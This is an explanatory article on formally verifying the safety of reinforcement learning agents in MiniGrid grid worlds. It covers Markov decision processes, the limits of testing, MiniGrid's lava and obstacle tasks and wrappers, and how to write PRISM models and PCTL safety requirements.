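# Verifying the safety of reinforcement learning agents on grid worlds such as MiniGrid

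## What does it mean to verify that a trained agent is safe?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and reward. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the outcome), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The learned behaviour is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, so a developer cannot tell from reading the code whether the agent might do something dangerous. Verification is one way to find out. It uses a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings to compute whether the agent can ever do something forbidden, or how likely it is to do so.

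A grid world is a small simulated room of square cells, with walls, goals and hazards. Grid worlds are convenient for verifying that an agent is safe because they have so few possible situations that a computer can often check them all.

### One agent in a room with lava

MiniGrid, a widely used library of grid worlds, includes a room simple enough to describe completely. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Lava Gap*, the agent has to pass through the one narrow gap in a vertical strip of lava to reach a green square in the opposite corner.

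The *state* consists of everything that matters about the situation at one moment, which here is the agent's cell, the direction it faces, and the positions of the lava and the goal. An *action* is something the agent can do next, here turn left, turn right or move forward. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into the lava or runs out of steps. The *reward*, given at the end, is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training is a search for a policy that earns a high reward on average.

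An agent scores 0 under this reward whether it steps into lava or runs out of time, so the score does not distinguish a deadly failure from a harmless one.

### From a decision process to a Markov chain

Computing anything about the room requires a precise description of it, and the standard one is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, including one initial state; a finite set of actions; a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and each action available in it; and labels that mark the states where facts such as "goal" or "lava" hold. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

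In the plain lava room, moving forward into a free cell succeeds with probability 1. On a slippery floor, the same action might succeed with probability 0.9 and move the agent sideways with probability 0.1.

An MDP does not specify which actions the agent takes, so the probability that it ends up in the lava is defined only once we fix a policy. A *deterministic* policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a *stochastic* policy draws its action from a probability distribution. Fixing either kind turns the MDP into a *Markov chain*, which consists only of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

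Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work through the step on a tiny example with four positions, A to D. From A, the action "up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. The policy picks "up" in A with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Down" never leads to B, so in the chain the agent moves from A to B with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In general, one adds up over all the actions:

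$$\text{Tr}_{\text{chain}}(s, s') = \sum_{a} \text{Tr}(s, a, s')\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\text{Tr}(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks $a$ in $s$. The formula assumes a *memoryless* policy, one whose choice of action depends only on the current state.

### Measuring reward, testing, verifying

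A developer can do three things with a trained agent that people sometimes call checking that it works.

The easiest check is to look at the average reward, which training already produces, but it is a poor guide to safety. Under MiniGrid's reward formula, a careful agent that always reaches the goal in 20% of the allowed steps earns 0.82 per episode. A hasty agent that needs only 10% of the steps earns 0.91 when it reaches the goal. If it falls into the lava in one episode out of twenty, it still averages 0.95 × 0.91, or about 0.86. Training that maximizes reward alone will therefore favor the hasty agent, even when the training works as intended. A harsher penalty for lava would shift the balance, but as Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, a penalty only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a limit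 on their probability.

Published experiments show the same gap. Gross and Spieker trained an agent to dodge two moving obstacles on a grid, with 100 points for every step without a collision. It averaged 6,194 points, or about 62 safe steps per episode. This average does not determine how likely the agent is to collide. If episodes stopped at 100 steps, an average of 62 could come from an agent that always crashes after step 62 (a collision probability of 1), or from one that crashes immediately in 38% of episodes and never in the rest (a probability of 0.38). Gross and Spieker computed that their agent had a 0.84 probability of colliding within 100 steps.

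*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) tracks how accidents accumulate during training. The agent moves through a room with lava and slippery tiles, on which it slides sideways with probability 0.1. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Averaged over five runs, an agent with no safety mechanism settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. This shows that reward can level off while accidents continue, although the accident counts do not measure the failure rate of the finished policy, because an agent in training is still exploring.

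A more direct method is to run the finished agent for many episodes and count the accidents, but this can miss rare failures. If an agent falls into the lava once in 1,000 episodes on average, then 1,000 test episodes will show no accident with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%. A tester needs roughly 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that one needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that the failure rate is below some small number ε.

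Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training, it failed about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the whole training run. They also built a tester that learned where to look from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. In the median case, it found a failure in 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. However efficient it is, testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence, an old rule that Katoen (2007) states in the lecture *Introduction*.

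Verification analyzes the model instead of sampling from it. A *model checker* is a program that takes a model with finitely many states and a precisely stated property, and systematically checks whether the property holds. A *probabilistic* model checker also handles chance. As Volk and colleagues describe it, the checker builds the model's states and transitions from a compact description, translates the question into a set of equations and solves them. It can return a yes or no ("is the probability of lava at most 0.01?") or the probability itself, up to some numerical precision. Because the checker doesn't sample, a path that occurs once in a million episodes always contributes one millionth to the result.

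### What a verification result consists of

Every verification result consists of a model, a property, a policy and a verdict. This scheme predates its use on learned agents. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verifying and synthesizing systems, lists three inputs (a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property) and one output, a yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. For a trained agent, the system is the policy and the environment is the MDP. A different policy, MDP or property may change the verdict.

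Whether a trained agent is safe can depend on how it chooses actions from its policy. Gross and Spieker checked an agent that climbs a wall and has to dodge falling objects, in a simplified version of the video game *Crazy Climber*. The trained policy was stochastic. The probability of ever colliding was 0.0 when they replaced the policy with a rule that always takes its most probable action, but 1.0 when they checked all the actions the policy might draw, even though the neural network was the same. A likely explanation is that the property had no time limit, so an agent that keeps climbing and occasionally draws a bad action will eventually hit something. The 0.0 result therefore applies only if the deployed agent never draws actions at random.

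Leaving out the policy changes the question again, because the model checker then computes the best result any policy could achieve in the environment. In the same experiments, for a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the probability of reaching the other side was 1.0 when the model checker chose the best actions and 0.7 when the trained agent chose them.

A property can also fail to capture what we want from the agent. For example, an agent that spins on the spot until time runs out satisfies "the agent never enters the lava". A better requirement is that the agent reaches the goal without touching lava, with probability at least 0.99. Formal languages such as PCTL can state such requirements exactly, but no software can tell whether the list of requirements is complete. *Sciduction* reduces the question of when verification is done to whether one has written enough properties,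 and the right ones.

A verification result holds only for the model of the environment, and it carries over to another environment only as far as the model is accurate there. A zero probability of failure on a dry floor, for example, is no evidence that the agent is safe on a wet one. *Trustworthy AI* (2020), an essay on applying formal methods to machine learning, treats the written description of the environment as the place where the assumptions become explicit. This is an advantage over a test report, which often leaves them unstated, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

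### One decision or a whole trajectory

Much of the literature on verifying neural networks addresses a narrower question than whether the agent will ever reach the lava. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates *step-wise* checks of a single decision from *multi-step* checks of whole trajectories.

Their example is a robot that steers by laser distance readings and can go forward, left or right. A step-wise check takes one situation, an obstacle straight ahead, and tests whether any reading within the sensor's margin of error would make the network choose "forward". This requires only the network and a range of inputs, not a model of the environment. A multi-step check tests whether the robot could ever collide when following its policy from any starting point in a given region. This also requires knowing how the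 environment responds to each action.

An agent can pass the narrower check everywhere and fail the wider one. Suppose that each step along the edge of the lava carries a 0.1 probability of slipping in. A policy that never steps forward into lava passes every check such as "facing lava, do not go forward". If its route takes three steps along the edge, it still ends up in the lava with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. Knowing whether to add a rule against walking along the edge, and how strict to make it, requires a model of how the floor makes the agent slip. Marzari and colleagues similarly point out that errors can compound, so a policy that is robust at every step can still violate safety over a long run.

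Checking a whole trajectory is harder because the number of states to consider grows quickly. The survey found no standard benchmarks for such checks, and only three of the methods in its comparison table are multi-step. Most verification on grid worlds checks whole trajectories.

### Why grid worlds suit this work

Model checking requires a finite number of states, which a grid world has. In a five-by-five room with a fixed strip of lava, the agent can occupy at most 25 cells and face four directions, so there are at most 100 states. Larger rooms with keys, doors and other moving figures have many more states, but still a finite number.

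The rules of a grid world are also known, because they are a short program. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and that real systems often violate this assumption. Grid worlds satisfy it easily. Pranger and Könighofer generate the formal model automatically from the definition of the room, so the dynamics don't have to be estimated.

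People can easily see failures in a grid world. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) had language models control an agent on a grid drawn with text characters. In one episode, the agent moved along below a row of lava, miscounted its column, concluded that it was under the gap and moved up into a lava tile. Anyone looking at the grid can find the mistake and the step where it happened. Uesato and colleagues had to choose how low their humanoid's head could drop before it counted as a fall. A grid world doesn't need such a threshold because the agent is either in a lava cell or not.

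## What does MiniGrid contain, and which of its tasks concern safety?

MiniGrid is a Python library of small grid-world tasks, which mostly involve navigating, opening doors and fetching objects. It began as a tool for graduate students at Mila, an AI research institute in Québec. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Minigrid & Miniworld* that they prioritized simplicity and easy customization. The library, called gym-minigrid in older papers, is now maintained by the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source reinforcement learning software. It has reached at least version 3.0.0, which EnvPool's *Minigrid* uses as the basis for a faster copy of the tasks.

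A minority of the tasks concern safety. EnvPool lists 81 ready-made configurations in version 3.0.0, not counting the language tasks described below. Nine contain lava and six contain moving obstacles.

### What the agent can do and see

The agent occupies one cell and faces one of four directions. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up the object in front, drop it, toggle (open a door or a box) and done (signal that the task is complete). It cannot step sideways or backward, so reaching the cell on its left takes a turn and then a move. In the lava tasks, the last four actions do nothing except use up a step, so the agent can always wait where it is.

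By default the agent sees a block of 7 by 7 cells ahead of it, but it can't see through walls or closed doors. The library calls this observation an image, though it consists of 147 numeric codes rather than pixels. Each cell has three codes: the type of object, its color, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The agent also receives its direction and a line of text, the *mission*, such as "avoid the lava and get to the green goal square".

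The largest lava map measures 11 by 11 cells, and the agent sees at most 49 of those 121 cells at a time. Different states can therefore look the same to the agent, which complicates verification.

### The task families

Sorted by what they demand of the agent, the 81 configurations fall into these groups:

| Demand | Examples | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Find a way through rooms or mazes | Empty, Four Rooms, Multi Room, Simple Crossing | 20 |
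| Use keys and doors | Door Key, Key Corridor, Locked Room, Obstructed Maze | 29 |
| Follow a one-line instruction about an object or door | Fetch, Go To Object, Put Near | 10 |
| Remember something seen earlier | Memory | 6 |
| Avoid lava | Lava Gap, Lava Crossing, Dist Shift | 9 |
| Avoid moving obstacles | Dynamic Obstacles | 6 |
| No set task | Playground | 1 |

The library also includes 96 configurations from BabyAI, a project on teaching agents to follow English instructions. The agent may have to go to an object, open a door, put one object next to another, or do several of these in order. *BabyAI* (2018) lists walls, doors, keys, balls, boxes and goals as the objects that can appear in its rooms. Lava is not on the list, so researchers using BabyAI to study safety have to add a hazard or define some ordinary action as forbidden.

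### Time limits and random layouts

Every MiniGrid task has a step limit. The default is 100, according to *API Reference*, an independent guide to the library's code, but individual tasks have their own limits. In BabyAI, the limit increases with room size and instruction length. The reward for success also depends on the limit. An agent that succeeds on the last allowed step receives 0.1, and a faster one receives more.

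In *NAVIX*, Pignatelli, Liesen and colleagues (2024) object that this reward is not Markovian. The same move from the same cell into the goal gets a larger reward early in the episode than late, so the reward depends on more than the current cell, direction and action. Most learning algorithms assume a Markovian reward, and Pignatelli and colleagues think this might call past results on MiniGrid into question.

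The objection matters less for verifying safety. Whether the agent steps into lava depends on where it stands, which way it faces and what it does, so a model of the room can omit the step count. The model needs the count only if the policy uses it or the requirement has a deadline, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps". Including the count multiplies the number of states by up to the step limit.

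At the start of an episode, the library runs a short function that builds the room by placing walls and objects, whose positions can be random. The same *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, produces the same room. If the user supplies no new seed, the next episode continues the random sequence and usually gets a different room. *Rank the Episodes* (2021), a paper on exploration, notes that most MiniGrid tasks work this way. An add-on called Reseed makes the task cycle through a fixed list of seeds, so the room never changes if the list has only one seed.

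Once the room has been generated, the environment in most tasks has no further randomness, although the obstacles in Dynamic Obstacles move at random. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues describe the default transitions as deterministic. An agent with a deterministic policy in one fixed lava room therefore follows the same path every time, so the probability that it enters the lava is either 0 or 1. The probability can fall between 0 and 1 only if the policy is stochastic, the room is chosen at random, or the experimenter adds noise.

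### Lava Gap, Lava Crossing and Dist Shift

Lava Gap, the room with one gap in a strip of lava, comes in sizes 5, 6 and 7. These sizes include the outer wall, so the smallest room has 3 by 3 cells inside. The strip has to separate the agent's corner from the goal's corner, so it must stand in the middle column, and the gap can be in any of three places. That gives at most three layouts. Each has seven cells without lava and four directions the agent can face, which makes 28 combinations of cell and direction. In the largest room, the strip can stand in three columns and the gap in five rows, which gives at most 15 layouts with 84 combinations each. With so few layouts and combinations, it is possible to check every layout.

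Lava Crossing requires more planning. According to the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page, streams of lava run across the room horizontally or vertically, and each has a single safe crossing point. The room generator always leaves a path to the goal. Three configurations have a 9 by 9 map with one, two or three crossings on the way to the goal, and the fourth has an 11 by 11 map with five.

Simple Crossing has the same structure as Lava Crossing, but with walls instead of lava. Walking into a wall loses the agent one step, while walking into lava ends the episode. Running both versions therefore lets an experimenter separate navigation problems from the effect of the lava.

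Dist Shift, short for distributional shift, tests what happens when the room changes after training. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the top-right corner without stepping into lava. The Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* page describes two slightly different variants, one for training and one for testing. The task comes from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds suite. The suite's code dates from November 2017 and is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

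Failure on the second variant shows that the agent learned something too specific to the first. Success is weaker evidence that what it learned generalizes, because the test covers only one new room. The mission text in Dist Shift is just an instruction to get to the green square, with no mention of lava.

Lava Crossing and Dist Shift have the same termination and reward rules as Lava Gap. These rules have been in place since at least 2019, when *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* described them in the same terms.

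### How much risk the reward tolerates

Lava and timeout both earn 0, so an agent that maximizes reward has no reason to prefer waiting to dying. Suppose it can either stand still until time runs out or try a move that kills it 99 times in 100 and otherwise leads to a reward of 0.73. Waiting earns 0 and the move earns 0.0073 on average, so the agent would choose the move. It would do the same for any chance of success above zero.

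The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two routes. Let the short route take $n_1$ steps and kill the agent with probability $q$, let the long route take $n_2$ steps and be safe, and let $T$ be the step limit. The short route has the higher expected reward whenever

$$(1-q)\left(1 - 0.9\,\frac{n_1}{T}\right) > 1 - 0.9\,\frac{n_2}{T}$$

If the short route takes 30 steps, the long route takes 60, and the limit is 100, the two rewards are 0.73 and 0.46. The short route has the higher expected reward as long as $q$ is below 1 − 0.46/0.73, or about 37%. If entering lava gave a reward of −1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to about 16%, which is still far above what most people would call safe.

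This trade-off arises only where moves can go wrong. In a standard lava room with a deterministic policy, a path right beside the lava is as safe as any other. During training, however, the agent usually tries random actions, so its distance from the lava matters.

The zero reward also makes it hard for an agent to learn to avoid lava at first. Until the agent reaches the goal, it receives 0 in every episode, whether it enters lava or runs out of time, so its rewards carry no information about the lava. It can begin to learn that lava is bad only after it has reached the goal at least once, because entering lava then means missing a reward it has learned it can earn.

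### Dynamic Obstacles and the meaning of a collision

In Dynamic Obstacles, the agent tries to reach a green square in a room that is empty except for moving balls. Researchers at TU Darmstadt and the University of Genoa contributed it for work on mobile robots. The agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, collides with an obstacle or runs out of time. The maps range from 5 by 5 to 16 by 16 cells.

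A collision earns −1, so the reward in this task distinguishes an accident from a timeout. If a successful risky dash would earn 0.73, the agent should wait unless its chance of success is above 1/1.73, or about 58%. In the lava rooms, any chance above zero was enough to justify the dash.

The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes an add-on called No Death that checks for collisions before each step. If the agent chooses to move forward and a ball occupies the cell in front of it, the move counts as fatal. According to a comment in the code, the check has to come first because the obstacles move after the agent does. An agent that steps toward a ball therefore collides with it even if the ball would have moved out of the way during the same step.

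The check does not show whether a ball can roll into an agent that stands still, or whether bumping into a wall also counts as a collision. Both points affect a safety result. For instance, if balls never hit a standing agent, an agent that only turns on the spot has a collision probability of 0. Anyone who builds a formal model of this task needs to take these rules from the code that moves the obstacles, because the short description in the documentation does not specify them.

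The balls also make the model much larger, because their positions are part of the state. An 8 by 8 map has 36 cells inside its walls. The agent and four interchangeable balls can be arranged in up to 144 × 52,360 ways, which gives about 7.5 million states. The largest Lava Gap room had 84 states per layout.

### Wrappers that change a safety experiment

A *wrapper* is code around a task that changes its inputs or outputs without changing the task's own code. Four of MiniGrid's wrappers matter especially for safety experiments because they can change the hazard or what the agent knows about it.

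No Death keeps the episode going after a fatal move and adds a negative reward instead, −1 by default. With the default penalty, an agent that crosses one lava cell and still reaches the goal earns slightly less than 0, so it would do better to wait. With a penalty of only 0.1, the 30-step route through one lava cell would earn 0.63, more than the 0.46 for the 60-step route that avoids lava, so a well-trained agent would cross the lava. In Dynamic Obstacles, the default penalty is added to the usual one, so a collision subtracts 2 points.

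With the wrapper, one episode can contain several lava entries, so the average number of entries per episode no longer equals the probability of dying.

Stochastic Action sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one. By default, it passes on the chosen action with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws one of the first six actions at random, which leaves out "done". The draw can also pick the chosen action, so an attempted turn succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1/6, or about 0.917. An agent that faces lava and tries to turn away walks into it with probability 0.1/6, or one in 60.

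This kind of slipping is mild because MiniGrid has no sideways step. To fall into lava while walking alongside it, an agent first has to turn toward it by accident (one in 60) and then move forward by accident while trying to turn back (another one in 60). The chance of both is roughly one in 3,600 for each step along the edge. On the slippery tiles that Pranger and Könighofer used, the agent slid sideways with probability 0.1. Two experiments described as having "10% noise" can therefore expose the agent to very different levels of danger.

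The task's seed does not control the random number generator that the wrapper uses to decide when to replace an action. Two runs with the same seed can therefore have actions replaced at different steps, so setting the seed is not enough to repeat a run exactly.

Fully Obs replaces the 7 by 7 view with an encoding of the whole grid, including the agent's position and direction. In a lava room, this gives the agent everything except the step count. In tasks with keys, the encoding also omits what the agent is carrying, so the agent has to infer that it holds the key from the key's absence from the grid.

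Symbolic Obs also covers the whole grid, but lists only each cell's coordinates and object type. It omits colors and door states, so a locked door looks the same as an open one. The missing information doesn't matter in the lava rooms, where the agent still receives its direction separately.

### Faster copies with different rewards

MiniGrid runs on an ordinary processor and is slow by current standards. NAVIX rebuilds MiniGrid's most widely used tasks in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics chips. Pignatelli and colleagues measured an average speedup of more than 45 times when running eight copies of a task in parallel. Their headline figure of over 200,000 times compares 2,048 agents training at once in NAVIX with a single agent training in MiniGrid.

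Speed like this helps testers find rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million episodes, a tester needs about 3 million episodes. If each episode lasts 100 steps, running them would take about 26 hours at the 3,145 steps per second that Pignatelli and colleagues measured for MiniGrid, and less than a second at NAVIX's peak rate.

Pignatelli and colleagues present NAVIX as an exact match for MiniGrid in its tasks, observations, transitions and rewards, but they changed the default reward so that it doesn't depend on the step count. The agent receives 1 for completing the task, however long it takes. Users can add a penalty of −1 for lava.

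The change affects how much risk an agent should accept. If finishing sooner earns nothing extra, even a small chance of death makes the short route worse than the safe one. But most training algorithms discount rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. If each step reduces its value by 1%, the 30-step route is better than the 60-step route in NAVIX as long as its risk of death is below about 26%. With MiniGrid's own reward and the same discounting, the threshold is about 53%. An agent trained in NAVIX may therefore be more cautious than one trained in MiniGrid, even if the rooms are identical.

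EnvPool's C++ copy stays closer to the original, and its developers test every task against it. They could not match Dynamic Obstacles by seed because the two programs use different random number generators, so they replay recorded transitions and check that the outcomes agree. This comparison is more useful for verification because the result depends on the rules of movement, not on the random sequence a seed produces.

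MiniHack's *MiniGrid* page describes a looser adaptation inside a toolkit based on the video game NetHack. It includes Lava Crossing and Multi Room, with versions of Multi Room that add monsters or replace the walls with lava. The reward for reaching the goal is always 1. Results on "Lava Crossing" can therefore come from tasks with different rewards, depending on which library the experimenter used.

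### What the standard library lacks

In much research on safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward for progress and a separate *cost* for harm after each step, and it maximizes the reward while keeping the cost below a limit. MiniGrid returns a reward but no cost. An experimenter can still reconstruct a simple cost in the lava tasks from how each episode ends. The library raises one flag when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava, and another when time runs out, so an episode that ends with the first flag and a reward of 0 must have ended in lava.

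MiniGrid has no slippery floor either. Stochastic Action disturbs the agent equally in every cell, so it cannot represent a room where only one corridor is slippery. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that the library's dynamics are idealized and that a policy learned there might need safeguards before real-world use.

The library also has no opponent. The balls in Dynamic Obstacles move at random and do not try to hit the agent. A collision probability computed for them is a poor guide to the risk in a room where something is chasing the agent, or where a designer wants to assume worst-case movement. MiniGridSafe, an extension of the library, adds some of these missing features.

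MiniGrid does not provide a table of transition probabilities, so someone has to derive them from the rules of the room. Its code takes one action and returns one outcome, which is enough for training but not for a model checker. MASA, a library built with safety in mind, does provide these probabilities. Its *Bridge Crossing* page describes two 20 by 20 lava worlds with separate costs and optional slipping, and a single command returns the full transition matrix.

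## How are a grid world and a safety requirement written so that software can check them?

A model checker needs a description of the grid world, covering what can vary in it and what each action does, and a statement of the safety requirement. MiniGrid comes with neither, so someone has to write them or find a program that does. Both are usually written in the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Storm and Tempest can also read this language. Tempest builds on Storm and adds support for games between several players.

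### What can vary in a room

In this language, a state is a list of variables with one value each. A MiniGrid room may need the following:

| What varies | Possible values | Tasks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's column and row | one number each, up to the size of the room | all |
| The agent's direction | four | all |
| The object the agent carries | nothing, or one of the objects in the room | keys, fetching |
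| Each door | open, closed or locked | doors |
| Each obstacle or loose object | a column and a row | moving obstacles, keys, fetching |

Walls, lava and the goal never move in a fixed layout, so they are constants in the model. The modeler can also leave out anything irrelevant to the requirement, such as the mission text. Pranger and Könighofer call the result a safety-critical abstraction and note that it can be much smaller than the full model.

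Choosing which details to leave out of the model requires care. For example, if a locked door stands between the agent and the lava, a model without the lock lets the agent reach the lava without first finding the key, so it may overstate the risk.

### A slippery tile in the PRISM language

Take a room of three by three cells. The agent starts in the top-left corner, facing east, and the goal is in the top-right corner. The cell between them is slippery, and the cell below the slippery one, in the center of the room, is lava. Whenever the agent tries to move forward from the slippery tile, it slides down into the lava with probability 0.1. The essential lines of a model are short:

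```
x   : [1..3] init 1;   // column, counted from the left
y   : [1..3] init 1;   // row, counted from the top
dir : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 east, 1 south, 2 west, 3 north

[forward] x=2 & y=1 & dir=0 -> 0.9:(x'=3) + 0.1:(y'=2);

label "lava" = x=2 & y=2;
label "goal" = x=3 & y=1;
```

The first three lines declare the variables, their ranges and their starting values. The fourth is a *command*. The word in square brackets names the action. The part before the arrow is the *guard*, the condition for the action to be available. Here, the agent must be on the slippery tile and facing east. The part after the arrow lists the outcomes with their probabilities. `x'` is the new value of `x`, and any variable an outcome leaves out keeps its old value. So the agent moves to column 3 with probability 0.9 and drops to row 2 with probability 0.1.

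The labels name the states that matter to the requirement. The full model contains the variables and commands in a *module*, and also has commands for turning, moving on dry floor, and the other directions on the slippery tile. For example, turning right is the single update `(dir'=mod(dir+1,4))`.

According to its documentation, PRISM reports an error if the probabilities in a command don't add up to one. This catches some typing mistakes, but not a wrong slip probability if the probabilities still add up to one. A modeler who knows the slip probability only roughly can give PRISM a range instead, such as 0.05 to 0.15. With that range, an agent that walks straight across the example room would reach the goal with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95.

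### How many states a small room has

An 8 by 8 MiniGrid map has 36 cells inside its walls, and the agent can face four directions, so a model of the agent alone has 36 × 4 = 144 states. A key can lie on any of the 36 cells or be carried by the agent, which multiplies the count by at most 37. A door can be open, closed or locked, which multiplies it by three. The full model is still small, with at most 15,984 states.

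Moving obstacles cost far more. Four obstacles with a variable for each one's cell give at most

$$144 \times 36^4 = 241{,}864{,}704$$

states. Most of these are redundant if the obstacles are interchangeable, because swapping two identical balls changes nothing. If the balls also always occupy different cells, only the set of occupied cells matters:

$$144 \times \binom{36}{4} = 144 \times 58{,}905 = 8{,}482{,}320$$

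This is slightly more than the 7.5 million arrangements in which no ball shares the agent's cell, because it includes 942,480 collision states. A modeler who cares only about whether a collision occurs can merge these into a single "crashed" state.

The models in published experiments are much smaller. Gross and Spieker built one with 15,625 states for their grid with one agent and two moving obstacles. This is 25 cubed, as expected when the agent and both obstacles can each occupy any of 25 cells. The model had about 1.5 million transitions, or roughly 98 per state, because each action can have many outcomes when the obstacles move too. In *TEMPEST*, Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) modeled a robot among other robots in a warehouse. With ten times as many shelves, the number of states rose from 5,184 to 186,624, a factor of 36.

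A step counter would also make the model much larger, but even a deadline usually doesn't require one, because the requirement can include the deadline and the model checker then counts the steps.

### Letting the library write the model

Pranger and Könighofer built MiniGridSafe partly because many people who train agents don't know the PRISM language. The user defines a room in Python, as in MiniGrid, and one call to `write_prism()` produces the model. The model file contains named formulas for regions of the grid, limits on movement and conditions that end the episode. It also contains commands like the one above for probabilistic moves, so a person can read the file and compare it with the room.

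The library also adds features that MiniGrid lacks, such as slippery tiles, which can push the agent to a neighboring cell with probabilities that the user sets. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's rooms, the agent may slip to the left or right of its intended move. Each tile also tilts in the direction shown by an arrow and has a fixed probability of sliding the agent that way, whatever action it chose.

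*Sticky actions* represent imprecise control. With some probability, the agent repeats an action several times instead of performing it once. An agent two cells away from lava can then fall in after a single decision to move forward, so a safe policy has to keep the agent farther away.

Other actors can share the room. The user gives each one a list of tasks to complete in order, and a task can be going to a cell, moving at random for a while, doing nothing or following a particular agent. The library writes the room as an MDP unless there are adversarial actors. In that case, it writes a *stochastic game*, in which the other actors choose their own moves and the analysis assumes that they choose the worst ones for the agent.

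Pranger and Könighofer describe the room and its model as "aligned by construction", since both come from the same definition. This removes errors from copying rules by hand, but an error in the translator would still affect every model it produces.

### How hand-written models go wrong

TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 10* (2025) gives students a picture of a MiniGrid room with lava, slippery tiles and cliffs that the robot can go down but not back up. Students then model the room by hand in the PRISM language and use Storm to compute the probability of reaching the goal from each state.

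The template students may start from declares a Markov chain rather than an MDP. A Markov chain has no choices, so when several commands apply in the same state, PRISM gives each an equal chance. If a student writes one command for each of the four directions, the model describes a robot that moves at random, and the computed probability applies to that robot.

Commands that overlap by accident are harder to notice in an MDP than in a Markov chain. Suppose the modeler of the three-by-three room writes a general command for moving forward and forgets to exclude the slippery tile. Two commands then apply on that tile, one with a slip and one without. The model checker treats them as two options, and the safest policy uses the one without the slip, so the straight route appears to succeed with probability 1 instead of 0.9. In a Markov chain, the same mistake would halve the slip probability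 to 0.05. PRISM warns about overlaps in a Markov chain, where they are usually mistakes, but not in an MDP, where they are a normal way to model choices.

#### Who moves first

If the agent and a moving obstacle, such as a ball, are separate modules in an MDP and their commands share no action name, only one of them moves at a time, and nothing in the model determines which. The model checker then selects which one moves, as well as which action the agent takes. When it minimizes the probability of a collision, it can select a strategy in which the ball never moves.

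Giving the commands a common action name makes both modules move at once, but then a label that defines a collision as "same cell" can miss a crash. If the agent and the ball are next to each other and each moves into the other's cell, they pass through each other without ever being in the same cell.

MiniGrid's Dynamic Obstacles code checks the cell in front of the agent before the balls move, so a step into a ball's cell counts as a collision even if the ball then moves away. If the ball leaves its cell half the time, a model that moves the ball first gives a collision probability of 0.5 for that step, while MiniGrid's rule gives 1.

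#### When the episode ends

The model must stop the agent when it enters lava. If the commands still apply in a lava cell, the agent can walk through the lava and reach the goal, and the model counts this as a success.

Leaving out time limits causes the opposite problem. An agent that has a 1% chance of finding the exit on each step will eventually find it with probability 1, but the probability that it does so within 100 steps is only $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A model with no time limit and a requirement with no deadline therefore make this agent look much more reliable than it is in MiniGrid.

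Step bounds can also be misleading. PRISM's *The P operator* defines a step bound as a limit on the number of transitions. In a game where two players take turns, each turn is a transition, so a bound of 14 covers only seven moves by the agent.

In a small room, a modeler can check for most of these errors by comparing the model with the simulator move by move. One layout of the smallest Lava Gap room has 28 combinations of cell and direction, and only three actions have any effect, so the check takes at most 84 comparisons.

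### Stating the requirement

PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, combines a condition on what happens during a run with a limit on its probability. In PRISM's notation, the first requirement for the lava room is

```
P<=0.01 [ F "lava" ]
```

Here `F` means "at some point in the future", and `"lava"` is the label from the model. The condition in the brackets is true of a single run if that run ever enters lava. The whole line is true of a state, usually the initial one, if the probability of ever entering lava from there is at most 0.01.

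The other common conditions need only a few more symbols. `G` means "always", `!` means "not", and `a U b`, read "a until b", means that b happens at some point and that a holds at every moment before then.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent enters lava with probability at most 0.01 | `P<=0.01 [ F "lava" ]` |
| The same, counting only the first 15 steps | `P<=0.01 [ F<=15 "lava" ]` |
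| The agent stays out of lava forever with probability at least 0.99 | `P>=0.99 [ G !"lava" ]` |
| The agent reaches the goal, without touching lava first, with probability at least 0.99 | `P>=0.99 [ !"lava" U "goal" ]` |
| The same, within 100 steps | `P>=0.99 [ !"lava" U<=100 "goal" ]` |

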